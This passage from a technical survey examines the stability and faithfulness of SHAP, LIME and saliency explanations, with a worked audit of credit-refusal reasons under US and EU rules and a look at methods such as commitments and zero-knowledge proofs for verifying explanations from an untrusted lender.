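Khan and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on datasets closer to a lender's: COMPAS, Adult and HELOC, which contains applications for home-equity credit lines. They measured astuteness, the share of nearby pairs of inputs whose explanations differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs, and averaged it over $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.1. They listed it beside PGI, a faithfulness score from the OpenXAI leaderboard that measures how far the predicted probability moves when the features the explanation ranks highest are perturbed. Higher is better for both.

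| Dataset and model | Astuteness: SHAP | Astuteness: LIME | PGI: SHAP | PGI: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, neural network | 0.130 | 0.506 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.276 | 0.515 | 0.274 | 0.232 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.530 | 0.670 |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 0.177 | 0.045 | 0.121 | 0.156 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.160 | 0.352 | 0.128 | 0.108 |
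| Adult, logistic regression | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.391 | 0.420 |

The more astute explainer was also more faithful in only one of the six rows, the neural network on Adult. It was less faithful in four rows. In the remaining row, the neural network on HELOC, LIME was almost four times as astute as SHAP, but their faithfulness (PGI) scores were equal.

Six rows aren't enough to establish a trade-off. Even if stability and faithfulness were unrelated, the more stable explainer would be the less faithful one in at least four of the five untied rows about one time in five. An explainer can also increase its astuteness by giving features small scores, and this doesn't lower its PGI, which depends only on which features rank highest. The table does show that an auditor can't use astuteness to pick the more faithful explainer.

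Astuteness doesn't always rank explainers the same way as other stability measures either. The same table includes Relative Input Stability, which measures the largest relative change in an explanation for a given relative change in the input. By this measure, the less astute explainer was more stable for both models on COMPAS and for logistic regression on Adult. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that robustness can conflict with correctness and regard robustness as only one part of an explanation's reliability.

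### Randomizing the network

If an explanation describes a particular trained network, it should change when someone randomizes that network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues based a test on this idea in 2018. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new attribution with the original after each step.

Lin and colleagues ran the test on their wine, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette networks, using ten random seeds, or three for Imagenette. They also explained the intact network twice to measure how much sampling alone changed the attributions. On the wine data, the removal-based attributions, including SHAP and LIME, had almost no correlation with the originals once the whole network was randomized. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient still had a correlation of around 0.5. The pattern was similar on the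 image datasets, and on MNIST the correlations for these two methods fell only slightly.

A likely reason is that both methods multiply a gradient by the input's distance from a baseline, and randomizing the network doesn't change that distance. If the distances and the two networks' gradients were all independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the absolute values of the two networks' scores would still have a correlation of 0.39. A doctor looking at such a map could mistake the bright parts of the picture for the parts the network uses.

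Lin and colleagues write that their bound for model changes suggests the good result for removal-based methods. However, the bound is an upper limit, so it guarantees that a small change to the model has a small effect on the attribution, but not that a large change has a large effect.

An explainer that returns the same unequal scores for everyone fails the test, because its correlation stays at 1. The explainer that divides its scores by 100 passes, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. An explainer that reversed the sign of every SHAP score would also pass, despite being wrong about every feature. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) therefore treats passing as a necessary condition for faithfulness that other tests have to supplement.

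### Chest X-rays and retrained models

Stability also depends on the explainer. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. They measured how much fine-tuning changed each network's saliency maps, so their experiment concerns changes to the model, not the input.

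They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. For each image they marked the area where the map exceeded 20% of its range, then divided the area that the two maps shared by the area that they covered together. A value of 1 means that the highlighted area didn't change. They did this for two explainers, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which weight the gradients at a late layer differently:

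| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 looks the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, though Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal. The difference between the two methods can be large for a single disease. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

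The choice of measure matters even more than the choice of explainer. ResNet50V2's old and new maps have the lowest overlap under both explainers but the highest correlation. Overlap favours maps that highlight large areas, since two random regions that each cover 80% of a picture have an overlap of about 0.67. The averages also give tuberculosis a weight of 0.53, although it accounts for only about 140 of the 3,354 test images.

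Elangovan and Ting recommend that medical device makers name the explainer in their regulatory submissions and revalidate any stability claims if they change explainers. This makes sense for certificates too, because a proof for one explainer doesn't apply to another.

Fine-tuning may also have changed which features the networks rely on, in which case a correct map had to change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for features that carry the same information. If income and savings are interchangeable in the training data, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income and the next a model that relies more on savings. A ranking that stays the same across runs and has no ties is then wrong about this pair for half of the models. Averaging the attributions over many models makes the ranking stable, but income and savings then tie. The tie may still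 be wrong for a refused applicant, because the lender used only one of those models.

### The case for stability

People who defend stability as a requirement argue that instability is evidence of a mistake. They don't usually claim that stability proves an explanation correct. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally about interpretability that, without robustness, several conflicting explanations can fit the same behaviour, so requiring robustness should help to find the faithful ones.

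*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* supports this with a theorem. If an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst infidelity in a small neighbourhood of the input is at least the gap between the two sensitivities. For example, LIME's bins can reverse the sign of the income score at a bin boundary even when the model is linear. The model responds to changes in the same way on both sides of the boundary, so the two explanations can't both predict its responses accurately.

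The argument fails if the model's responses also change, as they do between Ana and Ben. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that an explanation's robustness depends partly on the model's curvature, but that some explanations change faster than the model does. Only the excess change is evidence against the explainer. A correct explanation therefore needs to be only as stable as the model, and an auditor who gets different explanations for two nearly identical applicants should test how the model responds around each of them before blaming the explainer.

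The argument is even weaker for differences between repeated runs. Conti and colleagues point out that a faithful explainer can get a low score on their measure of run-to-run stability if two features matter about equally, because sampling noise keeps swapping them. A completely unfaithful explainer can also get the highest possible score.

### Faithfulness criteria disagree

All of this assumes that an auditor can tell whether an explanation is faithful. Integrated Gradients did well on Kiourti and colleagues' fidelity score but badly on the randomization test. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such conflicts also occur between tests that do not alter the model. For any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness (whether the prediction weakens when the named features are removed), there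 is a model and an input for which the two criteria rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

For example, a risk score might add 0.4 if an applicant has late payments, a court judgment or both, and another 0.2 for high debt. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.6. An explanation that names late payments scores higher on sufficiency, because that feature alone produces 0.4 of the 0.6, while debt alone produces only 0.2. An explanation that names debt scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing debt lowers the score by 0.2, while removing late payments changes nothing as long as the judgment remains.

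Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published faithfulness criteria in a common form to find where they disagree. Each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the criteria measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity more or less well. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A general requirement of faithfulness doesn't determine which of these to test, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

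One study examined the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants, using a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses the Shapley rule to divide the difference in score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. According to the study, a reference profile close to the approval threshold is justified because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant. The Shapley rule is harder to justify. Suppose that a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. If the card-use figure was a mistake, correcting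 it would lower the log-odds by 4, but the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would solve this problem, but it can miss factors that caused a penalty. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear in the notice.

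## A worked audit of the reasons given for refusing credit

Suppose a US lender uses a neural network to estimate each applicant's probability of default. When it refuses someone, it computes SHAP scores and sends a letter listing the four features that raised the estimate most as its reasons. One applicant's five highest scores are 0.15 for late payments, 0.11 for card use, 0.09 for income, 0.07 for length of credit history and 0.04 for recent inquiries. Her letter names the first four but not the inquiries. An auditor must decide whether the lender can defend that list.

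### What the lender has to tell her

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

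The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details that matter for SHAP:

- The number of reasons is not fixed, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

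The auditor first has to check that the model made the decision, because SHAP scores aren't always the right source for the reasons in a refusal letter. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the letter has to name the bankruptcy. If the applicant passes the model and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

These duties still applied in December 2026, although the CFPB had amended other parts of Regulation B in April. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes the test for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. It took effect on 21 July. Two organisations sued over these three changes in October, but they didn't challenge the notice requirements (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over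 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Customers who correct a figure may then want to know whether the error affected the reasons they received.

The closest European equivalent is Article 86 of the EU AI Act. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers people who suffer significant adverse effects from a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that assess a person's creditworthiness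 count as high-risk.

It is less clear when borrowers can use this right. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that don't include Article 86. But the rules that classify credit models as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Between those dates, a refused borrower can argue that the right already exists, and the lender can reply that no credit model is legally high-risk yet.

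Neither Article 86 nor the American notice rule requires similar applicants to get similar reasons. A certificate can support a claim that the reasons are reliable, but it can't prove that the lender has complied.

### From a bound to a ranking

If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, each SHAP score moves by at most $2Lr$ when the applicant's data changes by $r$, by the earlier proof for SHAP. At worst, one score falls by $2Lr$ while another rises by the same amount, so two reasons keep their order if the gap between their scores exceeds $4Lr$.

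The order of the four reasons in the letter has no legal significance, so the auditor needs only the gap between the fourth- and fifth-highest scores. Every other gap between a listed and an unlisted feature is at least as large.

As an illustration, let $L=0.5$ per standard deviation, which is the steepest slope of a logistic regression whose weight vector has length 2. The applicant's gap is 0.03, so the list is certain to stay the same only for changes smaller than

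$$r=\frac{0.03}{4\times0.5}=0.015$$

standard deviations. If the standard deviation of income is \$40,000, this is \$600.

The auditor can do better by bounding the gap directly. The difference between two SHAP scores is itself a weighted average of differences between predictions:

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big].$$

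The weights sum to 1, and under these weights $S$ contains any given other feature half the time. Let $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the changes in the two competing features and $q$ the sum of the squared changes in all the others. The gap then changes by at most

$$L\left(\sqrt{\delta_i^2+\tfrac q2}+\sqrt{\delta_j^2+\tfrac q2}\right)\le\sqrt2\,L\,r .$$

This raises the certified radius from 0.015 to 0.042 standard deviations (\$1,700 of income). The model $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero reaches the limit, so no smaller constant works for every model. If only one feature changes, the limit is $Lr$ and the radius is 0.06 standard deviations (\$2,400 of income).

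These figures depend on having a good value for $L$. If the lender can only estimate $L$ by multiplying the norms of the network's layers, and gets 50, the general radius shrinks to 0.0004 standard deviations, or \$17 of income.

A linear scorecard doesn't need a bound. Its SHAP scores are $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\bar x_i$ its average in the reference data. Only changes in the two competing features can affect their order, and the exact radius is

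$$r=\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sqrt{w_i^2+w_j^2}} .$$

With 20 equally weighted features and the same $L=0.5$, each weight is 0.11 and the radius is 0.19 standard deviations. This is more than four times the improved certificate and almost 13 times the first one. The general bound is smaller because it must also cover models that put their full slope on the two competing features.

### Two runs on the same applicant

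All these radii assume exact SHAP values. In practice, the software usually fills in missing features from a random sample of other people's records, often 100 of them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this sampling matters by running SHAP five times for each person, each time with a different sample of 100 records.

One of their examples is a high-confidence adverse prediction on German Credit. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

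They also counted how often the top-three lists from two runs differed by more than a reference level. Replacing one feature exceeds that level, so this is in effect the share of pairs with different lists. For FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the share was 28% on German Credit and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrower records. On the second dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, and CTE, a method that chooses a more representative sample, reduced this to 32.0%.

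An auditor who compared only the sizes of the scores would have missed the problem, because a tiny change can reorder scores that are nearly equal. Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between attributions, and close to 0% of pairs exceeded the reference level for that measure.

The percentages probably overstate the problem for refusal letters. The rankings use absolute values, so a feature that helped the applicant can appear in the top three. The percentages also cover everyone in the test data, not just the applicants a lender would refuse. Only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit had a serious delinquency, and low-risk borrowers may well have small attribution scores that lie close together. However, explanations of confident predictions weren't reliably more stable, and for several models on this dataset they varied more between runs than explanations of uncertain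 predictions.

For the applicant in this audit, suppose that the difference between her credit-history and inquiries scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the reference records. With 100 records, its standard error is 0.02, and about one run in 15 ranks inquiries above credit history. A certificate has to subtract a margin $e$ for this error:

$$r=\frac{(\phi_i-\phi_j)-e}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If $e$ is three standard errors, it is 0.06 with 100 records, which is twice the gap, so there is no certificate. With 1,600 records, the margin is 0.015 and the radius is 0.021, half the radius exact scores would give.

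For a model with few features, an auditor can evaluate every subset of features instead of sampling them. Give Me Some Credit has ten features and therefore 1,024 subsets, so the only randomness comes from the choice of records. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours for 9,000 people with 100 records each, or roughly 10 seconds per person. At that rate, using all 36,000 training records would take about an hour per person, which is too slow for every letter but feasible for an audit of a few dozen letters.

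Under Regulation B, differences between runs are a more serious problem than sensitivity to the applicant's data. Two similar applicants can have different principal reasons, and both letters can be right. But if the same applicant's letter lists credit history after one run and inquiries after the next, the reason she receives depends on chance, and one of the letters may leave out a principal reason. When two scores are this close, the lender could list both reasons, even if that makes five, which the commentary discourages but doesn't forbid.

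### Which applicants to compare her with

A lender can make its letters repeatable by using the same 100 records every time. A certificate computed with those records needs no margin for the choice of records. But the lender then judges every applicant against one random sample, and another sample might have led to different reasons.

For scorecards, the commentary describes two suitable comparison groups: people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either group, then report the factors on which she fell furthest short. If the scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, these shortfalls are exactly the SHAP scores for the chosen group, with the sign reversed.

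The two groups can give different reasons. Suppose that the pass mark is 160 and an applicant has 71 points:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall, first group | Shortfall, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Card use | 15 | 38 | 42 | 23 | 27 |
| Income | 20 | 36 | 39 | 16 | 19 |
| Credit history | 12 | 24 | 25 | 12 | 13 |
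| Inquiries | 14 | 24 | 29 | 10 | 15 |

The fourth reason is credit history with the first group and inquiries with the second. The commentary allows both methods, as well as any other method that produces substantially similar results. This is hard to apply to a neural network, which doesn't give separate points for each factor.

The same Lipschitz bound holds for every comparison group, so a certificate can't reveal a poor choice of group. Stable scores across reruns can't reveal one either. Hwang and colleagues also tried K-means, which replaces the records with a small set of typical profiles. Reruns gave nearly the same scores, so an auditor who tested only repeatability would have preferred this method. But on Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of the top-three lists, depending on the model, differed from those computed with all the training records. For a decision tree, the figure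 was 89% with K-means and 6% with ordinary random samples.

### Housing status has no small changes

A change of 0.042 standard deviations makes sense for income but not for housing status. It also means little for the number of late payments, where the smallest possible change is one.

Models usually convert housing status into several columns of zeros and ones, and moving from renting to owning flips two of them. The standard deviation of such a column is at most 0.5, so each flip is a change of at least 2 standard deviations, and the two flips together have a length of at least 2.8. With $L=0.5$, the certificate would require a gap of more than 2 between the fourth and fifth scores. Two SHAP scores for a probability cannot be more than 1 apart, so no applicant could get this certificate.

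SHAP can also switch separate columns independently, creating an applicant who both rents and owns. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by applying SHAP to the original feature and converting it to columns afterwards. This also gives housing status a single score, which the letter needs.

Direct testing works better than a certificate here. If a model has five categorical features with four options each, there are 15 ways to change a single feature and 1,024 combinations in total. At 10 seconds per explanation, an auditor could check every combination in under three hours. With exact SHAP values, these checks would prove which combinations leave the list of reasons unchanged while the applicant's other data stays the same.

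### Scores that auditors use instead

Most published audit methods measure stability by experiment. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, from August 2026, combines the noise-based robustness score described earlier with a measure of fidelity. To measure fidelity, it replaces the $k$ highest-ranked features with their averages, giving an altered input $x_{\setminus k}$, and computes

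$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The "Trust Score" is the average of robustness and fidelity, with equal weights by default.

The framework's test data comes from Madagascar and has 253 records, 83 features and four levels of malnutrition. The audit covered 30 test cases, with ten noisy copies of each. The highest Trust Score was 0.871, for SHAP on a random forest with extra limits on its complexity. Similar limits raised the score for all six combinations of model and explainer.

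The fidelity formula gives 1 when masking the supposedly important features changes nothing, yet the paper interprets a high value as proof that these features matter. A letter that named four features the model ignores would get perfect fidelity. For LIME on the neural network, a fidelity of 0.984 means that masking the top three features changed the prediction by only about 1.6%, but the paper treats it as evidence that they are important.

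Using $1-F_k$ instead corrects the direction and changes the ranking:

| Model and explainer | Robustness | Published Trust Score | Trust Score with corrected fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.812 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.46 |
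| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.52 |

LIME on the neural network drops from second place to last. With corrected fidelity, restricting the models also no longer raises any of the six scores noticeably.

SHAP on XGBoost now comes first, but its robustness score of 0.978 is misleading too. For some inputs, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. The framework adds a tiny constant to each score, which turns these empty explanations into ones that weight every feature equally. Any two such explanations are identical, so they count as completely stable. The paper acknowledges that they are uninformative but still includes them in the robustness score.

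The paper's interpretation of XGBoost's fidelity may also be too pessimistic. Fidelity was about 0.62 whether 3 features or 82 were masked, which the paper attributes to overconfident predictions. A simpler explanation is that the model relies on three features or fewer and both explainers usually found them, so masking the rest would make no difference.

Even a corrected Trust Score wouldn't be enough to check the reasons in a refusal letter. It averages over many people, so it can hide wrong reasons given to one of them. Its robustness component compares shares of importance, which can't be negative, so it presumably ignores whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. An auditor should report robustness and fidelity separately, along with the share of reruns in which the four reasons changed.

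### When a certificate changes the finding

For this applicant, a certificate wouldn't add much. The gap of 0.03 gives a certified radius of 0.042 standard deviations at best, and none with 100 reference records. A small certified radius doesn't show that the list is fragile, because the exact radius can be several times larger, as it was for the linear scorecard. The auditor would do better to search for a realistic change that alters the list. If the search finds one, the auditor can report it without a bound.

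Another applicant might have a gap of 0.20, which gives a radius of 0.28. Suppose the lender had used a credit report from a different bureau, and all 20 of her figures had shifted by 0.05 standard deviations. The total change has length $0.05\sqrt{20}=0.22$, which is less than the radius, so with exact SHAP values the auditor can use the certificate to prove that the four reasons would have stayed the same. Tests couldn't establish this as easily, because trying just ten values of each feature would take $10^{20}$ explanations, and random samples can miss a rare direction in which the list changes.

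For an error in a single figure, repeated testing is usually enough. The auditor can vary the applicant's income in small steps over the whole plausible range, including errors larger than the certified radius, and see where the reasons change. Testing can also show whether the reasons vary between runs. If 59 independent reruns on the same applicant all give the same four reasons, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs would give a different list. At 10 seconds per run, this takes about ten minutes.

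The voting method for saliency maps could certify each reason without a value for $L$, but the lender would have to show that the reasons selected by the vote are also the ones in the letter.

Many lenders use boosted trees, which have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the ranking certificate isn't available for them. For these models, the auditor's best evidence is exact SHAP values on a fixed comparison group, together with targeted searches for changes that alter the list of reasons.

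## Auditing a provider who controls the model and the explanations

The credit audit assumed the lender was honest. A lender that fears a discrimination claim has a reason to cheat, and it controls the model, the explainer and every answer the auditor gets. It could make decisions with one model and give the auditor explanations of another, and no certificate about input changes would reveal the substitution. A lender can also deceive the auditor with a single model. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide their reliance on a sensitive feature.

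### How far a change of model can move the explanation

Suppose a lender decides with a model $f$ and explains with a model $f'$, and the outputs of the two never differ by more than $\eta$. Theorem 2 of Lin and colleagues limits the resulting change in the SHAP scores:

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,\eta .$$

The proof is the same as for input changes, except that each prediction $v(S)$ now moves by at most $\eta$. For 20 features the published constant is 8.9, and the calculation that tightened the input bound reduces it to 2.6.

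For a refusal letter, the gap between two scores matters more. That gap is a weighted average of differences between two predictions, so it changes by at most $2\eta$. In the worked audit, the scores for the applicant's fourth and fifth reasons were 0.03 apart, so with exact scores and the same comparison group, any model whose outputs stay within 0.015 of the original gives her the same four reasons. An honest lender could use this bound after compressing its model to run faster.

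An auditor who distrusts the lender can't use the bound so easily, because $\eta$ has to cover every input that the explainer runs. For SHAP, these include the masked inputs, many of which don't resemble any real applicant. Let $\eta_{\text{real}}$ be the largest difference between the models on realistic inputs and $Q$ the share of filled-in inputs that are realistic. For models that output a probability, a lemma by Lin and colleagues then gives, after a small tightening,

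$$|v_f(S)-v_{f'}(S)|\le Q\,\eta_{\text{real}}+(1-Q).$$

If the models agree to within 0.01 on realistic inputs but one filled-in input in ten is unrealistic, the bound is already 0.109.

Suppose every applicant's income equals her savings. One model outputs income and the other outputs savings, so they give every applicant the same score, and no test on real applicants would distinguish them. But with a baseline of zero, SHAP attributes the whole score to income in the first model and to savings in the second. An applicant with 0.50 of each gets SHAP scores of (0.50, 0) from the first model and (0, 0.50) from the second.

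Removal by the conditional distribution avoids this by replacing missing features only with values that occur together with the known ones, so $Q=1$ and agreement on realistic inputs is enough. In the example, both models then get the same explanation, with each feature receiving half the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. But one of the two features gets credit for a prediction the model made without using it. If the unused feature were ethnicity and the used one a postcode that matched it perfectly, an auditor might welcome that result. Lin and colleagues see a trade-off, since conditional removal makes SHAP more robust to changes in the model but less robust to changes in the input.

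### What outsiders can check

Applicants, journalists and campaign groups usually see only decisions and the reasons given for them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many such cases outsiders would have to pool to tell whether the explanations match the model.

They treat an explanation for applicant $x$ as a pair $(R_x,g_x)$. $R_x$ is a region around her, and $g_x$ is a simple rule that should agree with the model's yes-or-no decision $f$ inside that region. For example, a lender might tell her that among people within certain ranges of income and age, it refuses those whose debts exceed 40% of income. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

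$$L(x)=\Pr\big[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\ \big|\ x'\in R_x\big].$$

The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss $L_\gamma$, which is the share of applicants whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. The locality $\lambda$ is the share of all applicants who fall inside the smallest region the explainer uses.

To test one rule, the auditor needs other people from the same region. Estimating a local loss to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 185 of them. If the region holds 1% of applicants, the auditor has to collect about 18,500 cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turn this into an algorithm that splits the cases in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. Ignoring logarithms, it needs about

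$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\epsilon_1$ is the relative error allowed in the threshold $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_2$ is the error allowed in the share of applicants.

Their lower bound has almost the same dependence on $\lambda$. With $\epsilon$ as the larger of the two tolerances, any auditor who has fewer than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

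cases will, for some model and explainer, get the wrong answer at least a third of the time. ($c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants.) The proof builds a family of models in which seeing only a few people from a region reveals nothing about how good its rule is. This is a worst case, which is a fair assumption about a lender that wants to deceive. But since the locality is the size of the smallest region, a few tiny regions can make it very small without making the audit much harder.

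Both bounds are roughly one over the locality, so everything depends on how large the regions are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which they have to be minute. The data lies on three concentric spheres that almost touch, and the model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. Take any point on the outer sphere, any ball containing it and any linear rule. In five or more dimensions, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball holds at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. With 20 features,

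$$3^{19}=1{,}162{,}261{,}467,$$

so an auditor would need over a billion cases, on average, to find one other person in the same region.

The published proof uses an inequality about spherical caps in the wrong direction, but the conclusion holds. With 20 features, the middle and outer spheres are 0.0000007 apart. A ball that holds a billionth of the data cuts out a patch reaching about 22 degrees from its centre. Over that patch, the sphere curves away from a plane by 0.07, about 100,000 times the gap between the spheres. A flat boundary can't stay between the two spheres, so a linear rule is wrong for about a third of the points.

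With a tolerance of 0.01, the proven minimum for an audit at this locality is only about 84,000 cases, not a billion, because the constant in the proof of the lower bound is $1/2592$. The lower bound also concerns a different kind of explainer, one that gives the same answer everywhere inside a box.

An auditor who wants only the average local loss needs far fewer than a billion cases. If every region holds a share $\lambda$ of applicants, then $n$ cases contain about $n^2\lambda$ pairs in which one person falls inside the other's region. At $\lambda=3^{-19}$, about 460,000 cases yield 185 such pairs, roughly enough to estimate the average to within 0.1. A regulator could collect that many cases from a large lender, but a group of applicants probably couldn't. The average also hides rare cheating, because a lender that invented the reasons for 2% of its applicants would raise it by at most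 0.02. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the threshold version of the loss because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

The spheres are an artificial example, and explanations for tabular data can be easier to audit. Anchors explains a prediction by returning a box in which the prediction rarely changes, and it makes that box as large as possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider its explanations auditable when there are few features. Gradient explainers and LIME are harder to audit because they don't report a region, so the auditor has to assume one.

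The framework doesn't cover SHAP, as the paper acknowledges, because a SHAP score doesn't come with a region or a rule. Neither the lower bound nor the algorithm therefore applies to it. Outsiders can check that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but a lender can pass this check by inventing all but one of the scores and setting the last to make the sum correct.

### Whether a certified explainer would help

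Suppose the lender proves that its explainer has a small Lipschitz constant. An applicant's explanation, once verified by an auditor, then limits the explanations the lender can give anyone within a radius $r$ of her. The auditor could cover the input space with balls of that radius and check one explanation in each.

If each of $d$ features runs from 0 to 1, the space has volume 1, and the number of balls is at least one divided by the volume of a ball:

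$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\Gamma(d/2+1)}{\pi^{d/2}\,r^d},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial.

| Features | Balls of radius 0.5 | Balls of radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 5 | 7 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 402 | 3.9 billion |
| 20 | 41 million | $3.9\times10^{21}$ |

Real applicants occupy only part of the space, so the auditor would never need more balls than there are applicants. But with many features, each ball may contain only one applicant. For 20 independent, normally distributed features, about one pair of applicants in five trillion is within one standard deviation of each other. A million applicants would probably include no such pair, so the auditor would have to check every applicant. Correlated features would bring applicants closer together and make the certificate more useful.

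Using a Lipschitz explainer doesn't make the regions larger, either. On the three spheres, an explainer could return the direction from the centre to the input. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet because of the model, its linear rules are accurate only in tiny regions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, likewise point out that theoretical guarantees for local explanations exist only for simple decision functions.

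The certificate gives outsiders one easy test. If two letters differ by more than the certified constant allows, either the certificate or one of the letters is false. The test does not catch a lender that gives every applicant the same false explanation.

### Proving that the explanation came from the model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) puts the burden of proof on the lender. Before it sees any applicants, the lender publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later find different weights that match it. The network's design is public, and the explainer's settings are either public or part of the commitment.

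Each applicant then receives a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that a calculation on secret data was correct, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The proof covers four steps:

1. The noisy copies are random. The lender commits to one random number in advance and the applicant sends another, and the sum of the two determines the copies. The lender therefore can't pick copies that produce convenient reasons.
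2. The distance weights match a published table of the exponential function.
3. The model's predictions for the copies come from the committed weights.
4. The linear fit is close to the best possible one.

Repeating the whole fit inside the proof would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues only check the answer. Every minimisation problem of this type has a companion problem whose values never exceed the true minimum. If the lender's fit has an error of 5.01 and the companion problem gives 5.00, its error is within 0.01 of the minimum.

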